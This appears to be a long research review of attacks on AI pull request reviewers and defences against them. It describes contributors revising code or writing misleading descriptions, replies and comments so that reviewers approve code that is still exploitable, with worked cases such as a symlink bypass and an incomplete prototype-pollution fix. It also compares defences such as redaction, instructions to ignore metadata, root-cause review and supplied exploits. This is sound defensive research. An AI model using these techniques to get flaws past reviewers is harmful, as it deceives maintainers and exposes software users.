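The success rates reported so far count approvals. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, published in October 2026, also requires that an exploit still work on the approved code. Under that rule, repeatedly rewriting the description succeeded on 13 of 159 vulnerabilities (8.2%) against a reviewer running Claude Sonnet 5, and on two (1.3%) against one running GPT-5.5. Attackers who revised the code instead did considerably better.

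### What counts as a success

The paper's test set, AFCRA-Bench, contains 159 disclosed vulnerabilities from 132 repositories. They cover 84 types of weakness and eight programming languages, though nearly half are in JavaScript code for the Node platform. Each comes with the vulnerable code, the developers' fix and a proof-of-concept exploit (a runnable test that triggers the flaw). The researchers kept a vulnerability only if the exploit worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the fixed one, whereas Alexopoulos and colleagues ran no exploits.

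This requirement matters most when the attacker can change the code. An attacker who fixes the flaw will probably win approval, and counting approvals alone would record that as a successful attack. So an AI evaluator runs the exploit on every revision before the reviewer sees it. If the exploit fails, the evaluator looks for another way to cause the same harm, and any adapted exploit must still fail on the developers' fix. A revision that removes the flaw goes back to the attacker. If the reviewer approves a revision but the evaluator can't confirm that it is exploitable, the attack counts as a failure.

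The evaluator can make mistakes, so a researcher checked its judgments on the 33 successful code-revision attacks against Sonnet 5. The researcher rated 66 examples, the approved code and the matching developer fixes, without knowing which were which. The researcher was too uncertain to label two of them, and 61 of the other 64 labels agreed with the exploit results. The check did not include revisions that the evaluator had called safe, so it can't show how many working exploits the evaluator missed.

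The exploit requirement makes little difference for attacks that change only the text. The vulnerable code stays the same in every round, and the researchers confirmed that it was exploitable before submitting it, so nearly any approval counts as a success.

### Text attacks tested again

The researchers compared four attacks, allowing each up to five reviews per vulnerability. The first, following Alexopoulos and colleagues, rewrote the title and description after each rejection. The second used five framings from *SEVRA-BENCH*, each in a separate PR: the three most effective, a neutral one, and one that credited the change to an AI agent. The third, from *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), put a made-up safety analysis in a code comment and refined it in response to objections. The fourth, the researchers' own attack, revised the code. Claude Sonnet 5 played the attacker throughout.

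| What the attacker changed | Successes against Sonnet 5 | Successes against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 33 of 159 (20.8%) | 25 of 159 (15.7%) |
| Title and description, after each rejection | 13 of 159 (8.2%) | 2 of 159 (1.3%) |
| Description, using five fixed framings | 7 of 159 (4.4%) | 2 of 159 (1.3%) |
| Code comments, after each rejection | 2 of 159 (1.3%) | 2 of 159 (1.3%) |

The 95% confidence interval is 4.8% to 13.5% for the 13 successes and 0.3% to 4.5% for each result of two.

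Even these low rates may overstate the effect of the misleading text. In the code-revision experiment, the first submission paired the original vulnerable code with a neutral description, and Sonnet 5 approved ten of those 159 PRs (6.3%). A single review of each neutral PR let through almost as many vulnerabilities as five rounds of rewritten descriptions did, and more than the framings or the comments did.

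The two methods also succeeded mostly on different vulnerabilities. Code revision failed on ten of the 13 that passed with a rewritten description, so the methods had at most three successes in common. At least seven of the ten PRs that passed on the first submission with neutral text therefore did not pass in the experiment with rewritten text. Either Sonnet 5's verdicts vary a good deal from run to run, or the persuasive text made it more suspicious, as one of the templates did in the main study. Submitting the neutral PR five times would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not do this. Their results therefore provide hardly any evidence that a misleading description, by itself, helped the attacker against Sonnet 5.

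The drop is even steeper for code comments than for descriptions. In their own experiments, Wu and Nita-Rotaru added comments that reversed between 91% and 100% of the correct detections that four vulnerability detectors had made without them. They tested 125 programs that could try to use a pointer that points to nothing. Two detectors were small specialised models, with four and seven billion parameters, and the other two ran on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

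Their attack also allowed many more attempts. It used ten styles of comment and revised each up to five times, for a maximum of 60 queries with misleading comments. The extra attempts can't account for the whole difference, because many comments worked on the first try. The most effective style, a false step-by-step security analysis, did so in 37% of cases across the four detectors. The October reviewers ran on much newer models and could test the code themselves. Either difference could explain why comments almost stopped working, and no experiment has separated the two.

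### Repairs that leave the flaw

A contributor who edits the code can add a missing check and still leave the program vulnerable, because a review comment usually describes one way the code can go wrong, while an attacker may have several ways to cause the same harm. The paper calls its attack AFCRA, for adaptive feedback-guided code revision.

The send package serves files over the web and should let users reach only the files in one folder. The vulnerable version checked requested paths badly, so a request could reach a neighbouring folder. The reviewer asked for a proper boundary check, and the attacker added one. The reviewer then sent its own web requests, found that the forbidden paths no longer worked and legitimate files still loaded, and approved the change.

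The new check examined only the text of the path. The program still followed symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to files elsewhere, so a link inside the permitted folder could expose a file outside it. The attacker had fixed exactly what the reviewer flagged, but the exploit still retrieved a file that should have been inaccessible. The reviewer's tests covered only the kind of request it had already identified as dangerous.

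The package glob-parent shows the same problem with a different type of flaw. A text-matching pattern took so long on certain inputs that an attacker could use it to tie up a program. The reviewer objected to the pattern, and the attacker replaced it with code that scanned the text directly. The reviewer confirmed that the pattern was gone but never timed the replacement, whose running time still grew with the square of the input's length. That was slow enough for the exploit to work.

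Against Sonnet 5, the attack had ten successes after the first review, 22 after the second, 26 after the third, 30 after the fourth and 33 after the fifth. Of those 33 successes, 23 needed at least one revision, and just over half of the 23 (12) needed only one. Code revision beat each of the three other attacks against both reviewers, and all six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

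GPT-5.5's results are the more worrying for a project that chose its reviewer for resistance to persuasion. It blocked nearly every text attack but approved exploitable code in 25 of the 159 code-revision attacks. At the reported costs, each successful code-revision attack on GPT-5.5 cost about $8, compared with $116 for each success with rewritten descriptions. Against Sonnet 5, the figures were about $13 and $26.

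The researchers gave the attacker the exploit from the beginning and did not count revisions that accidentally fixed the flaw toward its five-round limit. This is reasonable for a contributor who is deliberately restoring a known vulnerability, because such a person could test each revision privately. The rates would probably be lower for someone who had only a vague idea of how to exploit the flaw.

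Text attacks still succeeded on 12 vulnerabilities where code revision had failed, bringing the total across all four attacks on Sonnet 5 to 45 of 159 (28.3%). Some of those extra successes must come from having more attempts, since four attacks with five reviews each allow up to 20 reviews per vulnerability.

### The value of feedback to an attacker

The researchers repeated the code-revision attack against Sonnet 5 with less feedback to measure how much the reviewer's comments help the attacker. In one condition, the attacker learned only that the reviewer had rejected the change. In another, it also learned which part of the code the reviewer had flagged. In the full condition, it received the reviewer's explanation as well.

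| Feedback | Successes |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 19 of 159 (11.9%) |
| Verdict and location | 25 of 159 (15.7%) |
| Verdict, location and explanation | 33 of 159 (20.8%) |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows has firm statistical support. With full feedback, the attacker succeeded on 14 vulnerabilities where it had failed with the verdict alone, and it lost none. If feedback made no difference, each of those 14 changed results would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split this one-sided would be

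2 × (½)¹⁴ ≈ 0.0001

Adding the location gained eight successes and lost two. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Adding the explanation to the location gained ten and lost two, for which the probability is about 4%, but this is not significant after correction for the three comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that location and explanation together help an attacker, but not how much each contributes.

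Feedback may affect revisions more than it affects the overall success rates. The attacker has no feedback before the first review, so first-review approvals should be about equally common in all three conditions. If about ten of the 159 PRs passed the first review in each condition, later revisions added roughly nine successes with the verdict alone, 15 with the location and 23 with the explanation.

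The costs raise a small doubt about this comparison. The two runs with limited feedback cost $93 and $103, while the full run cost $421. An unsuccessful attack continues through all five rounds, so the less effective limited-feedback runs should have cost at least as much as the full run if feedback were the only difference. The gap may reflect how the researchers recorded or reused some of the runs, but it makes the exact size of the effect less certain.

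### Code, description and replies together

Real contributors can edit the code, rewrite the description and answer the reviewer in the discussion. The researchers therefore tested attackers who could combine these methods, again against Sonnet 5.

| What the attacker could change | Successes | Gained / lost compared with code only | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 33 of 159 (20.8%) | | |
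| Code and description | 41 of 159 (25.8%) | 17 / 9 | 0.337 |
| Code and replies | 36 of 159 (22.6%) | 19 / 16 | 0.736 |
| Code, description and replies | 70 of 159 (44.0%) | 50 / 13 | below 0.001 |

Adding only the description or only replies made no statistically clear difference, but adding both more than doubled the success rate. The combined attack reached 47 successes after two rounds, more than code revision achieved in five rounds.

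The middle columns also show that individual outcomes are unstable. When the attacker could reply to the reviewer, the result changed for 35 vulnerabilities, but the net gain was only three. The researchers ran each condition once, so much of this change is probably random variation, though a net gain of 37 is far too large to explain that way.

If the separate gains from descriptions and replies added up, the combined attack would have succeeded about 44 times instead of 70. The two may reinforce each other, for instance because a reply can defend a claim that the reviewer has already read in the description. The researchers did not test for this, and the separate gains are uncertain enough that their true sum could be well above 11.

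One successful attack involved a JavaScript package called collection, in which an outsider could tamper with properties that many objects share. The attacker blocked one of the two routes to the flaw and claimed that existing code already protected the other. That code checked a different value from the one the program later used, but the reviewer accepted the explanation without following the value through the code. In the code-only experiment, the reviewer had noticed the remaining gap and rejected the change.

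Misleading text achieved little when the vulnerable code stayed the same. In this case it accompanied a genuine repair, which let the reviewer confirm part of the description, and the false claim concerned only what the repair left unfixed. So the poor results for rewritten descriptions are not a good reason to treat descriptions as harmless.

### Familiar code as a source of bias

Code can also mislead a model without any false description or comment. Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I Know This Function* that models tend to recognise a well-known piece of code and assume it does what it usually does, so they may overlook a small change. For example, if a function looks like a standard test for vowels but leaves out the letter "u", a model may still predict that it recognises every vowel. The researchers call the deliberate use of this tendency a Familiar Pattern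 Attack.

Researchers asked models to predict the output of 50 short Python programs, then inserted altered versions of familiar functions whose results determined what the program did next. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 8.9%. It was 93.5% when the same functions were inserted in their normal form, so the added code alone did not cause the drop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 84.3% to 17.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 92.2% to 24.1%. A detailed warning about the attack, with an example, left average accuracy unchanged at 16.7%.

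These figures come from patterns chosen because they worked. The main test used the first ten effective patterns that the generator found. In a separate search, 1,000 attempts produced fewer than 100 effective patterns for each of two kinds of code. The results show how badly a model can misread code when an attacker looks for weak points, but they are weak evidence of how often models misread familiar code in general.

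Bernstein and colleagues presented the final work at the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, with results showing that the effect extended to newer models that reason at length before answering. According to their slides, patterns designed with such a model reduced the average accuracy of three reasoning models from 97.8% to 29.0%. The slides also report success rates of up to 97% against the coding agents Cursor and GitHub Copilot on 50 popular repositories. This figure is unrelated to the 97% in the main study. The agents could run the code, but the researchers concluded that they didn't do so because they relied too heavily on the familiar pattern.

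Most of these experiments measured whether a model could predict what a program does, and none measured whether a reviewer would approve a PR. They are separate evidence that the code itself can bias a model's judgment. The same bias might help a code-revision attack, because a repair that resembles a standard fix could make the reviewer less likely to check the details, but nobody has tested this.

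### Why 97% and 8% can both be right

In the closest comparison between the two studies, Claude Code approved all 17 vulnerable changes in the main study, while the Sonnet 5 reviewer, also running in Claude Code, approved 13 of 159 in the other. This difference is too large to be due to chance.

With neutral text, the two reviewers approved changes at similar rates. Claude Code approved one of 17 (5.9%) in the main study, and the October reviewer approved ten of 159 (6.3%). Their approval rates diverged once the attacker began to argue. Seventeen cases are too few for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that the October reviewer was much harder to talk out of its objections and not much better at noticing the flaws.

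| Difference | Main study, Claude Code | October test, Sonnet 5 | Can it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 4.5 generation | Claude Sonnet 5 | Plausible, only partly tested |
| Instructions | Each project's own | One prompt for all cases | Untested |
| Reviews allowed | Up to 11 | Up to 5 | No |
| Text the attacker could edit | Description, commit message and comments | Title and description | Untested |
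| Running code | Not allowed | Allowed | Plausible, untested |
| Earlier rounds | Hidden from the reviewer | Visible to the reviewer | Plausible, untested |
| Cases | 17 flaws in ten projects that use Claude Code | 159 flaws with working exploits | Untested |
| Success | Approval | Approval of exploitable code | Hardly |

The number of reviews can't explain the gap, because every successful attack on Claude Code in the main study needed at most four revisions, and so at most five reviews. The limit in October was also five reviews.

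The stricter definition of success can't explain much of it either. In the October test, the exploit already worked on the code that the text attacks submitted, so requiring a working exploit excluded few approvals. The same requirement might exclude some approvals from the main study if some reversals there did not restore a usable flaw. But Claude Code approved all 17 changes, so its approval rate would still be 100% without the harmless ones.

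The choice of reviewer matters. In the October test, rewritten descriptions succeeded 13 times against Sonnet 5 and twice against GPT-5.5. The surrounding software also differed, since GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Nobody has run a Claude 4.5 model through the October test or Sonnet 5 through the main study's test, which would directly measure how much newer models have improved.

Results from the same model suggest that better models don't fully explain the low approval rate in the October study. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, GPT-5.5 approved 4.8% of malicious PRs. The October researchers gave it five of the benchmark's framings for each vulnerability, and it approved two PRs in about 790 reviews, or 0.25%. The benchmark's filter for difficult cases explains some of the gap. But even if GPT-5.5 had rejected every PR that the filter removed, it would have approved 2.3% of the original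 2,250, about nine times the October rate. Something besides the model must have made the October reviewer tougher. This comparison can't identify the cause, because the *SEVRA-BENCH* agent could not run code, its instructions did not mention security, and the vulnerabilities were different.

The ability to run code is another possible explanation, because a persuasive description can't change a test's result. In the main study, Alexopoulos and colleagues refused Claude Code's requests to execute anything, so it had to judge each argument by reading. However, an agent that can run code may not do so, as the experiments with familiar patterns showed. The October paper has no version of the text attack in which the reviewer could only read the code.

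The record of earlier rounds could matter just as much. When the attacker changes only the description, the code that drew the earlier objections stays the same, so a reviewer that checks whether the author has resolved them should keep rejecting it. The reviewers in the main study had no such record. This explanation fits both results, but it is conjecture.

Differences in what the attacker could write probably matter less for Claude Code than for CodeRabbit. After Alexopoulos and colleagues deleted only the description, Claude Code still approved four of its 17 changes and CodeRabbit nine of its 15, so commit messages and comments were important for some attacks. The October version of the attack did not revise them. The October researchers also adapted the method as a comparison for their own attack and gave the attacker's model different instructions. A less persuasive attacker may account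 for part of the drop.

The choice of vulnerabilities could also have helped the October reviewer. The October flaws date from 2014 to 2024, while nearly all those in the main study date from 2024 or later, so models are more likely to have seen the October cases in training. A flaw with a compact, repeatable exploit may also be easier for a reviewer to demonstrate. However, the similar approval rates for neutral PRs give no sign that the October flaws were easier to catch. The main study's reviewer also had the advantage of being able to read the project's version history and search the web, while the October reviewer saw only the PR's code and its public review record.

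The two percentages also describe different situations. In the main study, the attacker practises in private and needs only one version to pass. In the October test, the attacker argues with the reviewer on a single PR, where every failed attempt remains visible. An attacker facing the newer reviewer could still practise on a private copy, discard the rejected PRs and submit only the version that passed. The October test did not cover this, so 8.2% is not an upper limit on how often rewritten descriptions can succeed against Sonnet 5, and the 97% from late-2025 models does not predict how often they would succeed today.

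## Defences tested on AI reviewers

A project can protect an AI reviewer from a false account of a change by hiding the account, or by making the reviewer check the code and the account more carefully. In the main study, hiding everything the author wrote removed the effect of the framing. However, hiding this text also removes honest explanations, and it does not stop an attacker who revises the code. Stricter checks caught 55% to 88% of a set of code-revision attacks that had succeeded, but they cost several times as much as an ordinary review. Nobody has tested both kinds of defence on the same attacks.

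### Removing the author's text

In the ICSE version, Mitropoulos and colleagues tested a defence called redaction. They deleted some or all of the metadata from the refined PRs and had the reviewers judge them again.

| Text the reviewer could read | Claude Code accepted | CodeRabbit accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Description, commit message and comments | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |
| Commit message and comments | 5 of 17 | 11 of 16 |
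| Comments only | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Commit message only | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| None of the three | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |
| Neutral text (baseline PR) | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |

These counts include unclear verdicts as acceptances, so the numbers in the second row are slightly higher than the four and nine outright approvals mentioned earlier.

Deleting the description blocked 12 of the 17 attacks on Claude Code but only four of the 15 on CodeRabbit. The attacker had also put the argument in the commit message and the code comments. When CodeRabbit could read both, it accepted eight changes beyond the three it accepted at baseline. It accepted one of those eight with only the comments and a different one with only the commit message. The other six apparently needed both texts, as did all four of Claude Code's extra acceptances. Two texts that agree may look like corroboration even though the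 same person wrote them.

A difference of one change could be due to chance, because CodeRabbit sometimes reverses its verdict on an identical PR. A project can't know in advance which text an attack will depend on, so it would have to remove all the text an attack could use.

Full redaction has one advantage over every defence that leaves the text in place. If *R*(*d*, *m*) is the review of diff *d* with metadata *m*, then after redaction

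*R*(*d*, *m*) = *R*(*d*, no text) for every *m*

The attacker therefore gains nothing by rewriting the text, however many versions they test beforehand. They can still resubmit the PR and hope for a different verdict, but the verdict rarely changed across repeated reviews of neutral PRs.

Redaction doesn't help a reviewer find a flaw that it misses in the plain diff. The changes that survived full redaction were the same ones the reviewers had accepted with neutral text, including the three that CodeRabbit approved because of a bug. An attacker can also leave misleading cues in the names of functions and variables. The March version suggests replacing these names with neutral ones before review, but the researchers did not test this. Redaction would also have little to remove from a code-revision attack with a neutral description, which succeeded on 33 of 159 vulnerabilities.

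A project that runs Claude Code in its own GitHub Action can strip the contributor's text before the review starts. A project that uses a hosted tool would need the vendor to offer a redacted mode, or would have to submit a stripped copy of each PR for review. According to Shahriar and colleagues, CodeRabbit puts the title, description, comment text and scanner results into its review prompt, and review tools often do this without separating the contributor's text from the code.

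### Telling the reviewer to ignore the text

The March version tested a simpler defence, an instruction to ignore the metadata and judge only the diff. With that instruction, Copilot rejected all 12 PRs it had previously approved or given mixed advice on.

Mitropoulos and colleagues combined the instruction with redaction for Claude Code, which had let 16 of the 17 attacking PRs through. With the description deleted, it rejected 11 of the 16. When the researchers added the instruction for the remaining five, it rejected four. The two defences together stopped 15 of the 16 PRs that had got through, bringing total rejections to 16 of 17. Both fractions round to the 94% that the March version reports. The one PR still approved was the change to the MCP software kit that Claude Code also approved with neutral text.

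One of the four was a change to whodb that restored a URL injection flaw. Without the description, the reviewer still approved the change and said the added comment correctly explained the code's behaviour. After the researchers added the instruction, the reviewer reported the flaw as high severity.

Some reviews still cited text that the instruction told the model to ignore. The commit message and comments remained in the model's input, so the defence depended on the model's ability to discount them. The experiment is also weak evidence of what the instruction does by itself, because Claude Code received it in only five cases and always after the researchers had deleted the description. In the ICSE version, the researchers removed the text instead, and the result was the same single acceptance. Five cases are too few to show whether removing the remaining text works better than an instruction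 to ignore it.

Thornton also tried a warning in his study of code comments. With the standard prompt, adversarial comments made the five commercial models miss 14 flaws that they had found in the uncommented programs. When the prompt described all comments as untrusted, they missed four. With a third prompt, which made the models list the program's inputs and trace them to dangerous operations, they missed ten. Thornton thinks a fixed procedure makes models less likely to notice unexpected problems, such as race conditions.

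The warning probably helped less than the drop from 14 to four suggests. With the standard prompt, the models also found 13 flaws after the comments were added that they had missed before. Many of the 14 misses may therefore have been random variation. The warning may also have made the models flag code as vulnerable more often in general, which Thornton could not detect because all his programs were vulnerable.

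Warnings look weaker once the attacker can respond to them. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that prompt warnings gave limited protection against comments refined with the detector's feedback, while isolating the code analysis from the comments or sanitising the comments beforehand worked much better. The tests on Copilot and Thornton's models had used only fixed text. In the March experiments with Claude Code, the attacker refined the description against a reviewer without the instruction and could not adapt after the researchers added it. A real project's instruction would often be in a public workflow file, so an attacker could refine a description against it too.

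### What honest contributors lose

*The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026) lists the reason for a change as one element of a description. A diff seldom shows this reason. For example, a contributor might remove a check because a new version of the framework already performs it. Without an honest description that says where to look for the replacement, the reviewer has to find it unaided or reject a sound change.

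Mitropoulos and colleagues tested redaction only on attacking PRs, so their results don't show how often it would cause this kind of mistake. A reviewer that rejected every PR without a description would have done even better in their experiment. They acknowledge the conflict with normal practice when they discuss Copilot, where a maintainer would have to suspect an attack to ask for a review without the metadata.

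A project could limit the loss by running two reviews. One would see only the code and decide whether the change was safe, and the other would read the description and comment on everything else. If the code-only review could veto the merge and nothing in the description could overturn that veto, misleading text would help an attacker no more than it would under full redaction. Honest contributors would still face some mistaken vetoes, but they would get useful comments from a reviewer that had read their description.

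Thornton had models review each program with and without its comments and counted every flaw that either review found. This recovered 20 of 57 flaws that the models had missed with adversarial comments present, compared with 17 when they reviewed only the version without comments. It also doubled the cost. He did not measure false alarms, so the number added by the second review is unknown.

### The dispute over comments

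Thornton advises against stripping comments because he says it hurts weaker models, whereas the ICSE results support removing comments and Wu and Nita-Rotaru favour filtering them. His evidence of harm is weak. DeepSeek Chat found 93% of the flaws with the adversarial comments and 89% after he stripped them, while Perplexity Sonar Pro went from 92% to 91%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did not get worse.

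Stripping the comments from a program produces the uncommented version, on which DeepSeek Chat had also scored 89% in the main experiment. The apparent harm from stripping is therefore the same four-point difference that was not statistically significant in Thornton's own test. Stripping also removes the comments that a model could earn credit for repeating under his keyword scoring. Perplexity's model was not clearly weak either, since it had the highest detection rate of the eight models on uncommented code.

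The studies also differ in how much harm the comments had done. Thornton's fixed comments caused almost no net harm, so stripping them could bring little benefit, and any useful information removed with them would be a loss. In the ICSE experiment, the comments came from attacks that had already succeeded. Stripping can therefore be worthwhile against a determined attacker but slightly harmful otherwise.

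Filtering avoids some of the conflict because it only has to remove comments whose claims the reviewer can't check against the code. But a model has to decide which comments those are, and that model also reads the attacker's text. The published results agree more than their recommendations suggest, but they don't show how much honest comments help a reviewer judge a real PR.

### Stricter checks on revised code

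*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* tested defences that keep the PR's text and require more work from the reviewer. The researchers took the 33 vulnerabilities on which code revision had succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 and reran the attack against reviewers with five different defences. The attacker still received full feedback and up to five reviews.

One reviewer had to run static analysis on the changed files and resolve every confirmed warning before approving the PR. Another inspected the entire diff again in every round, not just the latest repair. A third checked whether the revision prevented the underlying security violation, which the paper calls root-cause review. The fourth used the ordinary instructions with a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1. The fifth received the exploit for the flaw and had to run it before approving the PR.

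| Reviewer | Attacks caught, of 33 | Cost per case | Extra cost per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default review, Sonnet 5 | 0 (by selection) | $0.36 | |
| Stronger model, Fable 5.1 | 18 (55%) | $2.91 | $4.67 |
| Static analysis | 20 (61%) | $1.52 | $1.90 |
| Full re-review | 22 (67%) | $1.61 | $1.86 |
| Root-cause review | 23 (70%) | $1.58 | $1.74 |
| Supplied exploit | 29 (88%) | $2.21 | $2.10 |

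The cost per case is the total reviewing cost divided by 33. Default review cost $12 in total, and root-cause review cost $52. The last column shows the increase in cost over default review divided by the number of attacks caught.

These figures overstate how much more a project would pay to review an ordinary PR with a stricter reviewer. An attack ended once the reviewer approved it but continued if blocked, so the stricter reviewers also did more reviews. Default review took 77 reviews to approve all 33 attacks, and root-cause review took 128 if every blocked attack used all five rounds. On those counts, each default review cost about 16 cents and each root-cause review about 41 cents.

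Default review's score of zero also makes the defences look better than they are. The researchers selected the 33 cases because default review had approved them, and did not rerun it. Some attacks would probably have failed in a second run by chance. When other experiments gave the attacker more ways to edit the PR, the attack failed against the same reviewer on nine, 13 and 16 of the same 33 vulnerabilities. Those attackers used somewhat different methods, so this is only a rough control. But it suggests that a useless defence might have appeared to catch about a dozen attacks, which makes the 18 caught by the stronger model unimpressive.

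The ranking of the defences is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 83% for root-cause review and 38% to 70% for the stronger model. Root-cause review differed from full re-review by one case and from static analysis by three, and neither gap is a good reason to choose one defence over the other.

Root-cause review works only if the reviewer identifies the right cause. In the package jquery-validation, the attacker revised a text-matching pattern that took too long on certain inputs. The reviewer timed the new pattern on a difficult input, found that it was still slow and rejected it. In msgpackr, the flaw was an uncontrolled recursion that could crash the program, but the reviewer instead checked whether an attacker could modify shared object properties, and it approved code that still crashed.

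Supplying the exploit did not fully solve this problem. In url-parse, the reviewer accepted a repair that covered only HTTP addresses, although it had noticed the same behaviour with other kinds of address. Its other three misses also came from incomplete or mistaken testing, such as substituting a test for a different flaw, or from not having the software needed to run the test. A project that kept a working exploit as a test could use this defence against the return of a flaw it had already fixed, but it would have no exploit for a new flaw.

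The defences failed on different cases. At least one of the five caught each of the 33 attacks, and all five caught seven of them. The reviewer with the exploit was the only one to catch three of the attacks, so the other four together caught 30. Running those four would have cost about $7.60 per case, and a project that required all of them to approve would also get false alarms from each. The attacker would receive objections from all four, too, so the combination may catch fewer than 30.

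### Why 198 approvals do not settle false alarms

To see whether the stricter reviewers would reject good changes, the researchers gave all six reviewers the developers' own fixes for the 33 vulnerabilities. The reviewers approved the fix in all 198 reviews.

The lack of rejections is reassuring for genuine security fixes, which maintainers would especially want to avoid blocking. But the 198 reviews covered only 33 different changes, and a reviewer that rejected none of 33 fixes could still have a true rejection rate of up to about 9%.

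The fixes are also easy to recognise as good changes, because each one adds or repairs a protection and a reviewer looking for a flaw can see that the change closes it. Ordinary PRs include refactoring, new features and the removal of obsolete checks, which can look dangerous even when they are safe. A reviewer might approve every security fix and still reject many of these safe changes. The models may also have seen the fixes in training, since they were public.

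Small error rates matter because almost all contributors are honest. If a project received one attack for every 1,000 honest PRs and its reviewer wrongly rejected 2% of the honest ones, it would produce about 20 false alarms for each attack. Maintainers might begin to ignore the alarms. To estimate the false alarm rate, researchers would need to run the same reviewers on a large sample of ordinary PRs, including some that remove security code for good reasons.

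### Static analysis as a second source of evidence

Thornton instead ran the static analysis scanner first, then asked the model to verify whether each warning was a real problem. This recovered 27 of the 57 missed flaws (47%), more than any of his other defences, and required no more model use than an ordinary review. DeepSeek Chat detected 96.6% of the flaws with the scanner's help.

The test favoured this method because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that static analysis could detect every flaw in his set, so the scanner's warnings could point the model to the answer each time. Real scanners miss many flaws, especially missing permission checks, which depend on what a project's developers intend to allow. Naming the flaw in the prompt might also have raised the score, since a model could match the scoring keywords just by repeating the warning. Even with this help, the models missed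 30 of the 57.

Thornton's other defence searched the comments for suspicious phrases and warned the model about them, but it recovered none of the 57 misses. He concludes that deception had not caused the misses, so a warning about deception could not fix them. However, 17 misses disappeared when he stripped the comments, which fits poorly with that explanation unless those were mostly random variation.

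The two studies agree that static analysis can help, but neither shows that it protects a reviewer from a refined description, because Thornton used fixed comments and the October attackers changed the code. CodeRabbit already combines its models with static analysis tools, yet it approved 15 of the 16 refined PRs in the main study. A scanner's warning gives the reviewer evidence that the contributor didn't write, but that evidence is wasted if the reviewer lets the contributor's argument override it. This is a reason for the October rule that confirmed warnings must block approval until the reviewer resolves them.

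### A reviewer from another company

Adding a different model as a second reviewer may help more than replacing the existing one. In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), AI attackers hid new memory flaws in maintenance work on 14 open-source C and C++ libraries. The reviewer had to repair any dangerous change it found, and an attack counted as caught only if its exploit no longer worked afterwards. Across 1,088 working attacks, Sonnet 5 caught 85%, Claude Opus 4.8 88%, and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol 91%.

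Replacing Sonnet 5 with Opus 4.8 as the reviewer cut the share of attacks that survived review from 14.3% to 10.9%. A reviewer from a second company caught about two thirds of the attacks that a Claude reviewer missed, so adding one to Sonnet 5 would reduce the share that survived to roughly 5%. 28 attacks (2.6%) got past all three reviewers.

Most of the Claude reviewers' misses were approvals. In 79 of its 100 misses, GPT-6-Sol rejected the dangerous change but then repaired the wrong code. A project that simply refuses rejected PRs would have blocked those 79 attacks. Yang and colleagues counted them as misses because the system they were testing merges the reviewer's repaired version.

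Rejecting a PR for the wrong reason is less useful if the reviewer also rejects many sound changes, and the experiment did not measure how often it did so. If a project requires approval from two reviewers, an honest contributor has to satisfy both, so the second one can only add to the false rejections. In 427 of the attacks, the attacker could also alter existing commits in a series of 50 to 199 commits written by other people, which an outsider submitting one PR usually can't do.

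The results suggest checking for missing regression tests. A security fix often comes with one, which is meant to fail if the flaw returns. Among attacks based on a real fix, those that left out its test survived Sonnet 5's review 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those that kept every line of the tests. Many of the attacks without a test were also incomplete fixes, so the missing test may not have caused the difference. But a reviewer can see a deleted test in the diff without trusting anything the author says. In an mlflow case from the March experiments, once the description was gone, Claude Code objected that the change removed a security test without replacing it.

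### Verifying the author's claims

*SEVRA-BENCH* proposes an approach between hiding the author's account of the change and accepting it. The reviewer would first list the PR's claims, then check each one against the diff, the surrounding code, the tests, the project's history or independent outside evidence. The benchmark's weaker agents often skipped this check.

Some claims are easy to check, such as that the PR adds tests. Others take more work. If the description says that another function already performs a deleted check, the reviewer has to find that function and confirm that every dangerous input passes through it. Some deceptive descriptions in *SEVRA-BENCH* cited invented reviews and issues by number. On a live project, an agent with access to the records could look up such numbers. Finding a real ticket would not be enough to verify the claim, since an outsider may have written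 it.

The hard part is deciding how much weight the reviewer should give a claim it can't verify. Attackers will prefer such claims if they carry any weight, and they were already among the most effective framings in the benchmark. Giving them no weight in effect redacts them, leaving only the parts of the account that the reviewer can check. An honest contributor with an unverifiable reason would then need to supply evidence or persuade a maintainer.

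A reviewer can also verify a claim badly, as CodeRabbit did in the centreon case when its text search matched the attacker's comment. The check must examine something the attacker can't fake, such as the program's behaviour when it runs. Even the model that lists the claims has to read hostile text, and could overlook an assumption buried in a long argument.

Nobody has tested the full proposal against a refinement loop. The nearest experiment is in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, for which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer called PRGuard. PRGuard proposes a specific vulnerability, then looks in the repository for evidence that each condition for it holds. For a missing ownership check, for example, it would have to establish that users control the identifier, that the program looks up the record without checking its owner, and that access is supposed to be restricted. The threat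 model treats comments, documentation and tests supplied by the contributor as untrusted. But PRGuard checks the vulnerabilities it suspects, whereas *SEVRA-BENCH* proposes that the reviewer verify the author's claims.

Chen and colleagues score each review on three yes-or-no questions: whether it blocked the PR (*V*), whether it identified the actual vulnerability (*I*), and whether it supported that finding with evidence from the repository (*E*). A block is "attributable" only if all three hold:

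*A* = *V* ∧ *I* ∧ *E*

A version of PRGuard running on a DeepSeek model blocked about as many of 31 malicious PRs as CodeRabbit did. The PRs came from projects that had contributed nothing to PRGuard's knowledge base. PRGuard identified the real vulnerability 1.38 times as often as CodeRabbit. In the 14 cases where the flaw was a missing protection, each reviewer blocked nine, but PRGuard identified three times as many of the flaws.

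PRGuard and CodeRabbit also each blocked ten of 12 PRs containing previously unknown vulnerabilities. All ten of PRGuard's blocks were attributable, compared with four of CodeRabbit's. Chen and colleagues warn that this comparison favours PRGuard, because PRGuard had found the 12 vulnerabilities.

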